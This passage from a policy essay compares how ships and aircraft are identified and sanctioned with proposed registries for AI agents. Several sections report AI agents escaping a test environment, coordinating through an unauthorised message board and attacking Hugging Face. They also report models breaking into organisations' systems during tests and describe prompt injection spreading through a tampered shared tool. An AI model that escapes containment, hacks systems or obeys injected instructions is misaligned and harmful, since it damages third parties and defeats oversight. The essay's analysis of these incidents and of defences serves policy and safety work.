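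Governments also sanction individual ships. An EU listing bars a ship from EU ports and bars EU companies from serving it. The list includes the ship's IMO number, so a ship stays listed even if it changes its name or flag. The EU had listed nearly 700 ships of Russia's shadow fleet by July 2026, according to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026). EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* puts the EU's total at 677 and Britain's at 655.

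Diplomats have pressed flag states to remove such ships from their registers, and Panama has removed more than 650 since 2019. But RUSI found that a removed ship can often get another flag within days. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly registered them. In July 2025, Britain and the EU sanctioned the private company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's register. No binding rule requires registries to warn one another about ships they expel, and only 13 take part in a shared database set up for this purpose.

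### The right of visit

On the high seas, normally only the flag state may stop a merchant ship. Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign warships a limited "right of visit", which lets them board a merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it of piracy, slave trading or, in some cases, illegal broadcasting. A warship may also board a ship that appears to have no nationality, or to be hiding that it shares the warship's nationality.

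The boarding party checks the ship's papers first and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss. A navy therefore needs good evidence before boarding, and IMO's record of false flags can supply some. A sanctions listing alone does not justify boarding, because Article 110 does not mention sanctions.

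The law is less clear on what the warship may do once it has confirmed that a ship is stateless. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to verify a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it on sanctions grounds. The United States has long held that any country may apply its laws to a stateless ship. Other governments and many lawyers think a country needs some further connection, such as a crime under its own law.

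### Two tankers that sailed on

The EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean, Operation Irini, began in 2020 to enforce an arms embargo on Libya. In 2026 it received authority to check flags. By August 30, EU forces had boarded six suspected shadow-fleet tankers (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*). The master of one, the *Toa Payoh*, at first declined to cooperate, so an Italian frigate sent its boarding party by helicopter.

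On November 13, EU forces in Operation Irini boarded the tanker *Midag* and found it sailing under a false flag. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) traced the ship's history. In May, as the Panamanian-flagged *Midas*, it had spent nearly 23 hours at a Russian oil terminal on the Pacific, and its reported draught had increased from 6 metres to 14.7. The United States sanctioned the ship later that month for carrying Iranian oil. The ship changed its name in July, and S&P Global's database has listed it since then as falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe.

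The boarding confirmed what a database had shown for four months. During that time the *Midag* had waited off Sri Lanka, sailed up the Red Sea and passed through the Suez Canal into the Mediterranean. Authorities at the canal could have stopped it far more easily than a warship could at sea. Two days after the boarding, it was north of Algeria, still heading west.

Spanish commandos boarded the *Soufia 1* on December 1, about 70 nautical miles off Oman, in the first such boarding by Operation Atalanta, the EU's anti-piracy mission in the western Indian Ocean. The 24 crew members did not resist. The commandos photographed the ship's documents, and after further consultation the mission confirmed that the tanker, which had once flown Mozambique's flag, now had none. The tanker was carrying no cargo, and the frigate let it continue its voyage.

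For the owners, the direct consequence was probably a few hours' delay. The mission told gCaptain that information from such boardings could support new sanctions or action by the authorities at a ship's next port. Both tankers were already under sanctions, so action at the next port matters more, and it requires a government there that wants to act.

### Ships that did not sail on

A coastal state can do more in its own waters. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which flew Djibouti's flag although Djibouti said it was not registered there. Estonia treated the ship as stateless, which meant the ship had no right to freedom of navigation. Unlike the EU missions, Estonia also had a port nearby and inspectors who could hold the ship until it met safety rules.

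The detention lasted about two weeks. In September 2025 French forces boarded the same ship off France's Atlantic coast, by then under the name *Boracay* and the flag of Benin, and France let it leave within days. Its permanent IMO number made it easy to recognize as the same ship, but neither government used that knowledge to take it out of service.

France has since imposed larger costs, releasing one tanker in February 2026 after a payment of several million euros, according to ABC News. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers since the start of the year. Even if all of them were on the EU's list, they would make up about 2% of it. For the $40 million tanker in the example, a 2% annual risk of losing the ship would cost the owner $800,000 a year on average,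 less than half of the gain, and some seizures are temporary.

### Less trade, or the same trade elsewhere?

France's defence minister says the shadow fleet carries about 80% of Russia's oil exports, according to EU Insider, so the listings have not put these ships out of business. But that share doesn't measure how much oil Russia would have sold without the sanctions, or at what profit. EU Insider argues that a tanker at risk of boarding costs more to insure, crew and charter, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

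There is better evidence that ships have changed flags and routes. RUSI names eight smaller registries, including those of Cameroon and Tanzania, that have offered flags to the shadow fleet as Panama and others became stricter. By July 2025, Britain had asked 343 ships passing through the English Channel about their insurance, around 40 a month. The following month the *Blue*, a sanctioned tanker carrying Russian oil to India under a false Beninese flag, appeared off Ireland instead of in the Channel, presumably to avoid these questions. RUSI relies on such cases and on discussions with insurers, banks and lawyers, so it can show that ships changed flags and routes but not how many gave up.

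Other sanctioned ships have moved to Russia's register. A foreign navy can no longer claim that such a ship is stateless, and a Russian warship may accompany it. A Russian fighter jet escorted the tanker *Jaguar* in 2025, and Russia detained a Greek-owned tanker that had just left an Estonian port. European boardings may therefore have made the ships' declared identities more accurate without stopping much oil.

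On December 4 governments meeting in Paris promised more boardings and closer coordination. Some also plan to question crews in their territorial waters about their ships' insurance, which would extend the British approach. The agreement creates no new power to seize ships, and gCaptain does not list the United States among its supporters. Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026) reports an agreement to extend sanctions to maritime services and to the ships' captains. A captain, who has a name, a career and perhaps a European bank account, is much harder to replace on paper than a shell company.

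The European Commission has also proposed listing more than 70 further tankers and banning ships insured in Russia. All 27 EU governments have to agree, and some oppose parts of the package.

### Putting pressure on registries through the FATF

RUSI wants to penalize flag states for careless registration. It proposes that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons, should also examine ship registers. The FATF and its regional partners already send teams to assess countries' laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses can be put on the FATF's public "grey list", after which foreign banks tend to treat customers from that country as riskier. A small country that earns a little from its ship register might lose far more if its banks had trouble moving money.

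The proposal relies on existing rules. More than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to freeze the assets of people and companies under UN sanctions for spreading weapons of mass destruction, and to deny them services. RUSI argues that a ship is an asset and registration is a service, so a registry should screen its applicants. The FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific has started to look at this. In 2024 it called the Marshall Islands' register "well regulated" and told Nauru to urgently review its own.

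These obligations cover only UN sanctions, and Russia can veto UN sanctions on itself, so a registry could satisfy the FATF and still accept a tanker that carries Russian oil. RUSI replies that a registry which checks owners, insurance and sanctions lists for one purpose will have the information for every purpose. That helps if the registry is careless, but one that welcomes sanctioned ships, as Russia's does, will still accept them. Stricter registries might also lead more ships to falsely claim a flag, so RUSI also wants the FATF to assess how countries supervise private registry companies on their territory.

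### Airspace with a controller at the entrance

The FAA rarely has to track down aircraft that lack ADS-B, because their pilots usually want permission to enter certain airspace. American rules require ADS-B at 18,000 feet and above, in most airspace above 10,000 feet, and within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports, among other places. Close to those airports, pilots also need a controller's explicit permission. Pilots of aircraft without ADS-B can request an exception, normally at least an hour in advance, and controllers can refuse if they are too busy.

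A small aircraft may legally fly without ADS-B in much of the airspace away from large airports, so the owner of an old two-seater can avoid the expense by staying there. An airline has no real choice, because it needs to use large airports. The rule limits where a pilot without ADS-B can fly without requiring anyone to prove that the pilot has bad intentions.

This works because of several conditions that are missing at sea. Radar shows the controller an aircraft even if it sends no ADS-B signal. The pilot has to talk to the controller and eventually has to land, and the FAA can suspend the pilot's licence after the flight. A tanker on the high seas needs nobody's permission to continue, and it can choose a port that makes few checks.

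Exemptions can defeat the rule. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington was not broadcasting ADS-B, but controllers still let it fly beside one of the country's busiest airports.

The rule also doesn't catch a smuggler who flies low, calls no controller and lands in a field. Air forces can send fighters to intercept the aircraft and order the pilot to land, but they have few safe options if the pilot ignores them. An amendment to the Chicago Convention requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Physical interception is therefore a last resort in the air, as it is at sea.

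### Who can stop an agent?

An AI agent also depends on organisations that can refuse to serve it, although none of them controls every way in.

| Who | What it can refuse or stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | A purchase, or all payments from an account | An agent that does damage without paying, for example by sending false tips |
| Website | A form, an order or a login | An agent that looks like a person using a browser |
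| Cloud provider | The rented computer on which an agent runs | An agent on a laptop or with another provider |
| Deployer | One instance, or every agent on its system | An agent that its user runs without a deployer |

Payment firms and websites can check every request at almost no cost, while a navy boards only a few ships a year. If they reliably refused agents that failed, p would be close to 1 and even a small penalty might be enough. Deployers and cloud providers can also shut an agent down, which is the nearest equivalent to seizing a ship. But a user who still has the software can restart it elsewhere, whereas the owner of a seized tanker has to buy another.

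Some companies are already building such checks. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes a toolkit from World (formerly Worldcoin) that lets agents prove a human manages them before a platform admits them. Requiring a different human for each agent could deter someone from running thousands of them. But a shop trying to recover its money would still have to find out who the human was.

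These checks affect only agents that ask to be let in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. More than 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of an investigation by the evaluation group METR. The agents exploited security flaws, so a rule that refused service to unregistered agents would not have kept them out. As the deployer, OpenAI was much better placed to stop them than any registry.

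### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's tax office, health services and banks already require electronic identification, so they could enforce an identity scheme for agents more easily than most websites. In June 2026 the government announced that it would create "AI ID codes" for agents. According to the Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the aim is to let people give an agent limited powers, such as preparing a payment but not making it, without giving it access to everything.

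Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which banks and public registers all use to refer to that person. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) compares the code to an address rather than a lock, because it is not secret and knowing it gives no access. An accountant can file a client's taxes under the accountant's own code, and the system records who gave permission, what it covers and when it ends. An AI agent that uses its owner's login leaves no such record.

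In the design Ilves describes, the owner would receive a second code, probably beginning with 9, and could attach permissions to it. The same code could serve dozens of agents and stay the same when the owner changed software. Like any number that identifies a principal, it would not show which agent had acted.

Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, sets out the ministry's plan as of September. Registration would be voluntary. An owner could, for example, let an agent pay bills of up to €100. A bank could set its own limits, ask the owner to confirm certain payments or refuse agents. The government was preparing three trials, in which agents would summarise ten years of blood tests, file tax declarations and pay bills. The September plan let people have several agents with different purposes, but the government later limited it to one registered agent per person and left companies out for the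 time being.

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need to authenticate itself and sign documents about as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card.

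Ansper is right that a code that works like an address must be paired with authentication. If agents had broad powers but weaker authentication than people, a thief would attack the agent instead. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* notes that Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove.

No ministry had approved the draft bill by the deadline for comments, but the cabinet approved it on November 12, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026). Teige reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) that the bill would amend the Public Information Act. It needs a vote in parliament to become law.

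Because the scheme is voluntary, its success depends on what happens to people who ignore it. Somebody can still give an agent their own PINs and let it act as them, and the bank may never notice. Banks could make registration attractive by refunding an agent's mistakes only when it had used its own code, but the published plan includes no such rule.

### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would require large online platforms to let users appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them, on the same terms as the users themselves. To get this access, the company that provides the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and certify that it meets its duties to follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records that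 others can audit.

The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, which would end the provider's right to use the platforms' special access points for agents. The provider could also face fines calculated per user. A platform could refuse an agent for a good reason, such as a security risk, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC, which could review it. This would make it harder for a shop to use security as an excuse for excluding a rival's assistant, the motive Perplexity attributed to Amazon.

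The registry would list providers rather than individual agents. To trace a particular order, investigators would rely on the provider's records and on technical standards that NIST would choose or develop for checking an agent's identity and permissions.

Davis Wright Tremaine's main criticism is that the bill leaves open who pays when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised. A user might ask for a good hotel in New York and get a far more expensive one than expected, or a web page might trick the agent into buying something. The registry would help the parties find one another, but they would still have to resolve who pays.

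The law firm also points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Perplexity's Comet assistant works much like this. A provider that the FTC had removed could therefore try to regain access with such an agent, because services would treat it as a human user and not ask for the provider's registration.

Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and cited the attack in support of a wider package of AI bills. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, although Warner could introduce it again.

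### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a blockchain register with three levels. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would record more about the agent and offer legal protections, including limited liability, as an incentive. For full registration, the agent's backers would also post a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss. They would also adopt a contract, readable by both people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes.

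The bond provides compensation even when identification does not lead to the principal. If a registered agent wrongly orders $8,000 of coffee and its principal has disappeared, the seller can claim on a $10,000 bond. The principal also has $10,000 at stake from the start, so the threat of a penalty does not depend on finding them later. The bond is much less useful if the agent does $1 million of damage. Werbach would then let courts disregard the limit on liability and hold the people behind the agent liable.

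No legislature has adopted the proposal. Its greatest weakness is that it relies on the incentive of limited liability, which appeals most to people who expect to be sued. A swindler who doesn't expect to be found gains little from that protection and can skip registration.

Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and thinks that insurance would encourage registration without a government mandate. Shipping only partly supports this. Large tankers carry oil-spill insurance mainly because a treaty requires it and ports ask to see the certificate. Websites or payment firms would have to do what the ports do, and turn away agents without a bond even when that meant losing a sale.

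## Who may see the identity, and what else it is used for

Ports, banks and navies can act on a ship's identity because AIS broadcasts it to everyone in range. Pirates and business rivals can also receive the broadcast.

Selective disclosure means showing each party only the part of a record that it needs. A barman needs to know that a customer is over 18, but a driving licence also reveals the customer's name and address. Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. AIS and ADS-B offer almost no selective disclosure, and both have had a lot of function creep.

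### AIS as evidence

Governments made AIS compulsory to prevent collisions and to help coastguards. Satellites and tracking websites later made the data available worldwide. Police forces and navies now use it to look for smugglers and illegal fishing, and the US government asks insurers and banks to monitor it in its sanctions advisories.

Companies also use tracking data against each other. In one New York arbitration, a charterer wanted a shipowner to transfer a cargo of gasoline near Aruba to a tanker called the *Beauty One*. The owner refused after obtaining records from a tracking service that showed the tanker had visited Venezuelan ports several times in the previous year. The arbitrators sided with the owner, even though the *Beauty One* was not on any American sanctions list.

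Critics argue that such uses give captains a reason to falsify a safety signal. If only nearby ships used AIS, a captain carrying sanctioned oil would gain little from sending a false position and would run a higher risk of collision. Once a bank can check the same signal a year later, the false position is worth money. Other crews share the collision risk because the tanker isn't where their screens show it.

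The usual reply is that these ships already had reasons to hide. Smugglers avoided patrols long before AIS existed, and a patrol boat could use AIS to find them even if no court accepted it as evidence. The American trawlers that stopped transmitting off Alaska were probably hiding from competitors, since the authorities could track them anyway.

This explains why ships switch AIS off better than it explains why they broadcast false positions. A crew that wants to avoid a patrol or a rival can switch AIS off. The tankers that broadcast false visits to Khor al Zubair needed a believable voyage on record because banks, buyers and governments had started to check. Banning the use of AIS for enforcement now would probably not restore true positions, because cargo buyers and journalists could still check them.

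LRIT has been used less for purposes other than its original one because only governments receive its reports, and IMO's rules require them to respect the commercial confidentiality of the data. Even so, a company that handles these reports for governments has allegedly offered similar data to commercial customers.

### Ships under attack

Two shipping associations supported compulsory AIS but warned IMO that a continuous broadcast could endanger ships, which is partly why masters are allowed to switch it off. In December 2004, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the internet, saying it could harm the safety and security of ships and ports, and urged governments to discourage it. Publication continued because anyone can buy a receiver.

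The Houthi attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea, which began in late 2023, were the kind of harm the committee had feared. The Houthis said they were targeting ships with links to Israel, and apparently used commercial tracking products to study ships' owners and past voyages. Some crews put messages such as "ALL CHINESE CREW" into their AIS broadcasts, hoping to be spared.

Official advice on switching off AIS differed. In March 2024 the US Maritime Administration strongly advised American ships in the southern Red Sea to turn it off, unless the master thought this would make the ship less safe. A month earlier, UK Maritime Trade Operations had warned that switching off AIS made a ship only slightly harder to track and could make it harder for navies to help. It suggested leaving the next port out of the AIS broadcast instead, a simple form of selective disclosure. The Houthis attacked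 ships whether AIS was on or off, so neither policy offered much protection.

A ship that followed the American advice also left a gap in its record, which a bank's software might later treat as a sign of sanctions evasion.

### The FAA's two privacy programmes

ADS-B lets anyone with a receiver follow a particular aircraft. The FAA offers owners two kinds of protection, one that restricts what some companies may display and one that changes the broadcast.

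The FAA sends live flight data to companies, including flight-tracking websites. As its *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)* explains, an owner can ask the agency to withhold an aircraft's data from these companies. The owner can instead ask that the companies receive the data but not show it to the public, which still lets the owner pay one of them to track the aircraft privately. A 2024 law requires the FAA to offer private owners this kind of protection.

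LADD binds only the companies that use the FAA's data and the websites that choose to take part. Flying's *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* points out that people who collect the radio signals themselves don't have to block anything.

The second programme gives an aircraft a temporary ICAO address that the public register does not link to its owner. According to the FAA's *ADS-B Privacy*, the aircraft must also use a call sign from an approved company. The owner has 30 days from receiving the new address to program it into the transponder, fly with it and obtain a report showing that it works. The FAA can still identify the aircraft and its operator for the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security or the local police. In December 2024 the agency exempted these records from freedom-of-information requests and let owners ask for a new address every 20 days,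 as reported in AIN's *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024).

The temporary address is valid only in airspace that the United States manages. An owner may use it from New York to Los Angeles but not to London, nor from Minneapolis to Boston if the route crosses Canada. Observers can still follow the aircraft's position. If an aircraft parks under one address and one starts up in the same spot under another, it is probably the same aircraft, according to Flying. The registration mark on the outside also stays the same, so one photograph taken at a known time and place can link the temporary address to the owner until the address next changes.

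The programme therefore makes casual tracking harder but won't stop somebody who is determined to follow one aircraft.

### Landing fees

In 2024 a few Florida airports became the first in the United States to use ADS-B data for automated landing fees, according to *Flying*. By October 2026 more than 100 American airports had signed up to a billing service from Vector Airport Systems, which uses ADS-B and other data to track aircraft and invoice their operators (AIN, 2026, *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire*). Austin's city council has since approved a contract with the same company (Walsh, 2026, *Austin Approves New Landing Fee Program for General Aviation Aircraft*). Los Angeles County uses ADS-B data to find aircraft it can charge property tax on, and pilots are challenging the practice (Walsh, 2026, *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for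 Aircraft Taxes*).

Pilots see this as a broken promise. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) states in *Bills to stop ADS-B misuse introduced in Congress* that private pilots spent more than $600 million to meet the 2020 requirement, after assurances that ADS-B would serve only safety and efficiency. The head of the FAA told senators in May that the agency disapproves of using the data to collect revenue.

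Airports reply that the pilots already owe the fees, and that the money helps pay for safety projects. Todd Hauptli, who leads the American Association of Airport Executives, told a Senate hearing in June that some pilots had threatened to turn off ADS-B to avoid paying, as Ryan reports in *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill* (2026). Hauptli was criticizing the pilots, but the threats also support their argument that billing makes the signal less reliable. Nobody has published a count of pilots who carried out the threat. American rules generally require a pilot whose aircraft has ADS-B to keep it on, so turning it off would usually be illegal. Fees could also lead owners who fly only where ADS-B is optional not to install it, which is legal and would be much harder to notice.

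Tax agencies also want to keep the data. In Bloomberg Tax's *States Slam Air Privacy Act as Tax Dodge for Personal Jet Owners* (2026), they describe the proposed federal limits as a tax shelter for private jet owners. The consumer group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy calls the limits a "tax break for the jet-set". In a poll it commissioned, 25% of voters opposed the limits at first, and 49% did after hearing arguments from both sides (Ryan, 2026, *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*). The Congressional Budget Office expects the lost revenue to be small.

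Three states restrict the use of ADS-B data to charge aircraft fees. Montana's law, passed in May 2025, covers aircraft under 9,000 pounds, according to AOPA. Since July 1, 2026, Florida has barred airports from using the data to charge for landings, departures or entry into the airspace around an airport. The Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 828 (HB 730)* (2026) covers taxes as well as fees, and AIN reports that it protects private flights in aircraft under 12,500 pounds.

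No federal law bans using ADS-B data to bill aircraft owners or operators. The House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 in April for the ALERT Act, whose Section 105 would require an owner's or operator's consent before anyone used ADS-B data to raise revenue from them. It would also generally stop officials from opening a civil investigation on the basis of ADS-B data alone. The Senate's ROTOR Act had no such section. Walsh's account of the December agreement on the two bills mentions no limit on billing.

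Even where a ban applies, airports may still charge landing fees if they identify the aircraft in some other way. After Florida's ban on ADS-B billing, the city of Kissimmee proposed to install cameras and raise its fees for fixed-wing aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Kissimmee Proposes Cameras After ADS-B Billing Ban*). Owners would gain no privacy and might pay more, but they would no longer save money by switching off a safety device. Shipping has no equally cheap substitute, because cameras cannot track a tanker across an ocean.

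### A different identifier for each shop

Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI agent's ID could contain details that only some parties can see. For example, a government investigator might see the user's name, while a shop would see only whether the agent's instructions contained an attempt to bypass its safety rules. They warn that whoever receives a name can pass it on, intentionally or not.

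A shop can also learn a lot without a name. If the café owner's assistant showed the same identifier to a coffee wholesaler, a pharmacy and a recruitment website, the three could combine their records and find that one customer was ill and looking for a new job. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers are meant to prevent this. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) make them the basis of a design that came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. "Pairwise" is a term from login systems, where it means a separate identifier for each pair of user and service. Applied to the café, it would work like this:

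1. The café owner proves their identity to a registry, which records them as the agent's principal.
2. When the assistant first deals with the wholesaler, it receives an identifier for that shop only, say K7Q2. For the pharmacy it receives a different one, say 9XMB.
3. The wholesaler asks the registry whether K7Q2 is valid. The registry confirms that a registered principal stands behind it, without giving the name.
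4. The assistant uses K7Q2 for every later order, so the wholesaler can recognise a returning customer or refuse one that didn't pay.
5. If there is a serious dispute, the wholesaler takes K7Q2 and its evidence to the registry, which can look up the principal and disclose the name after due process.

A registry can generate such identifiers with a hash function, H, and a secret key, k:

identifier = H(k, principal, shop)

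The same principal and shop always give the same result, while a different shop gives an unrelated one. The key has to be secret because a city has few enough cafés that anyone could otherwise calculate the hash for each one and see which gave K7Q2. The agent also needs a separate signing key for each shop, since two shops that saw the same public key could use it to match their records.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a number plate, because both mean little until someone looks them up. But a plate is less private, because it shows the same characters to everyone on the road.

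In their design, the wholesaler decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for parts of a profile that lists the agent's model, test results, principal and permissions. For a $360 order, confirming that the identifier exists might be enough. A bank asked to move a large sum could insist on the principal's name.

Pairwise identifiers can also support per-customer limits. If the registry issues one per principal rather than one per agent, a concert venue can limit a fan with 1,000 agents to four tickets without learning who the fan is. But a shop that has been cheated can't warn other shops, because they know the swindler by different identifiers. Only the registry can link those identifiers, so it would have to handle complaints.

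### Who has to be trusted

The design moves the privacy risk from the shops to the registry. The café owner has to trust the registry to protect its records, resist improper requests for them and not sell them. If shops contact the registry about every order, the registry also learns where each principal shops and how often. The registry could avoid this by giving the agent a signed statement that a shop can check by itself, but then the shop might not notice if the registry withdrew the statement.

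The damage from a breach depends on what the thief obtains:

| What leaks | What the thief learns |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler's records | Everything that K7Q2 ordered |
| The wholesaler's and the pharmacy's records | Two sets of orders with no identifier in common |
| The registry's records | The principal behind every identifier, but not what they bought |
| The registry's and the shops' records | Each principal's purchases at all of those shops, by name |

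Hadfield and colleagues propose keeping sensitive data in escrow with a neutral third party. If the registry held the identifiers and the escrow company held the names, a thief would have to break into both.

The second row of the table overstates the customer's privacy, because coffee beans need a delivery address. If the pharmacy delivers to the same address, or both shops see the same bank card, they can match the customer without any identifier, just as an observer can match an aircraft that changes its transponder address while parked. Pairwise identifiers are most useful for agents that search, ask questions or book appointments without revealing much else about their principals.

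### Agent IDs as a means of surveillance

Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent's activity can reveal more than ordinary web browsing. Visits to several airline websites suggest that somebody wants to travel. The instructions to an agent might show that the traveller has a medical condition, has a spending limit and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

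Chan and colleagues concede much of this. An incident report with times and details of what an agent did could be enough to identify its user. Investigators who find IDs useful may press for them to contain more information. Thieves could steal the deployer's list of which user each ID belongs to, and a government could force the deployer to hand it over. Shops could record IDs as they now record cookies (the small files websites use to recognise a browser) and build a picture of a user's preferences. Advertisers and political campaigns could then try to influence the agent itself.

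They also worry that if a shop found certain kinds of users were involved in fraud more often, it might refuse their agents, including those of people who had done nothing wrong.

The objection is strongest against one permanent identifier that works everywhere. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) cites earlier research showing that such identifiers allow tracking across services and make it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Estonia's planned agent code would be such an identifier if every bank and agency saw the same number. Pairwise identifiers answer most of the objection about shops and advertisers, but they don't protect anyone from a government that controls the registry.

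One critic of Chan and colleagues' proposal would require IDs only for agents that work for businesses and governments. The critic argues that to certify a personal assistant as safe, an ID provider would need to know its instructions and everything it had stored, which could include its user's illnesses, travel plans and love life. Independent oversight might prevent abuse in a liberal democracy, but most people don't live in one. Under the critic's plan, a personal agent would carry at most a user ID, perhaps with its model version, and the police would need a court order to learn more.

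A shop can't see whom an agent works for, so a company that wanted to avoid the rule could present its agents as personal ones. The shop would have to identify the principal to find out. Some agents do both business and personal work, like an assistant that orders beans for a café and a birthday present for the owner's sister. Private individuals can also run scams.

A rule based on what the agent does is easier to apply, because the shop or bank can see the request. Chan and colleagues would start with large payments and with services that let agents contact people. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Neither proposal requires a provider to read the agent's whole memory, although some of the optional certificates would. A registry that discloses names only after due process gives personal agents much the same protection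 as the critic's court order.

That protection is weak where the courts obey the government. Users there are safer if nobody collects their names, and for many purposes nobody has to. Flanagan notes that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without knowing who granted it. A seller could accept payment in advance instead of a name, though it then couldn't trace a criminal. A tip line could keep accepting anonymous messages from agents and limit how many it takes from one connection, so that a frightened witness could still use an assistant to write to the police.

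## The adversaries a register of agents would face

Swindlers are a reason to build a register and frightened witnesses are not, though both may want to keep their names out of it. To judge whether a register would work, its designers need a threat model, a description of who might defeat it, what they want, what they can do and what would count as failure.

Ramil and colleagues base their threat model on STRIDE, a software security checklist that sorts threats into six kinds. The threats they cover include impersonation, swapped models, an owner who denies responsibility for an agent, an agent that overspends or continues after its permission has expired, and a flood of agents that exhausts the system. STRIDE doesn't distinguish between attackers, although a defence that stops a swindler may not stop a government using the same attack.

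A register fails if someone harmed by an agent can't use it to find a person who is accountable for the agent, finds the wrong person, or finds the right person but can do nothing. Six parties could cause such a failure, including one that wants the register to work.

| Party | What it wants | What it can do | How the register fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest operator whose agent malfunctions | To run a useful agent | Keep logs and stop the agent | Nobody notices the damage in time |
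| An outsider who hijacks a registered agent | To act under somebody else's identity | Put text where the agent will read it | The identifier leads to another victim |
| A fraudster with many identities | To cheat and start again with a clean record | Register as often as the price allows | The identity is worthless by the time anyone checks it |
| A company behind shells | To profit from an agent without paying for its damage | Choose the registry and the country | The entry names a company with no assets |
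| A state | To spy or sabotage without blame | Change its laws and instruct its registries | The agent is exempt, or the entry is false |
| An agent with no human operator | Whatever goal somebody once gave it | Pay for its own computers and perhaps copy itself | There is nobody to find |

### An honest operator whose agent malfunctions

The Army helicopter near Washington is the equivalent case in aviation, because its crew probably thought they had turned on a signal that a faulty setup was blocking.

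Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products, then malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site can block the agent, but it can move on to the next. If it shows the same ID everywhere, the deployer receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. Chan and colleagues concede that a deployer might ignore the complaints.

This defence also depends on a site noticing that something is wrong, because a victim can't use an identifier if it doesn't know it had a visitor. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and none of the three had detected it, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026).

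The operator may not know either. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the three incidents but missed a fourth, which had happened in January. The company discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A smaller company might not have kept the transcripts.

### A registered agent hijacked through text it reads

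A hijacked agent is like a ship misled by counterfeit navigation signals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how a hijacking could spread from one agent to many. Many agents might rely on the same public tool, such as a source of market prices. An attacker who tampered with the tool could hide instructions among prices that were still correct. Some agents would obey the instructions, and others would repeat them in summaries for agents at other companies. Dozens of organisations that had never dealt with each other could be affected within hours.

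Every identifier involved would be genuine, so investigators who followed them would reach the café owner and other victims instead of the attacker. The attacker would also control many identities without having registered any. A limit of one identity per person wouldn't help, because each would belong to a different real person.

Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools, that tool registries quickly withdraw compromised ones, and that agents treat whatever a tool returns as information and never as an instruction. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test how an agent behaves while it is running and attach the result to its ID. But a signature shows who published a tool, not whether it is safe, and a test proves little about an agent that later reads a malicious page. Treating what a tool returns as information also requires the agent's software to tell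 information from instructions, which the attack makes difficult. Hard limits on spending and on the number of actions are cruder but more dependable, because they cap the damage even when the hijacking succeeds.

### A fraudster with many identities

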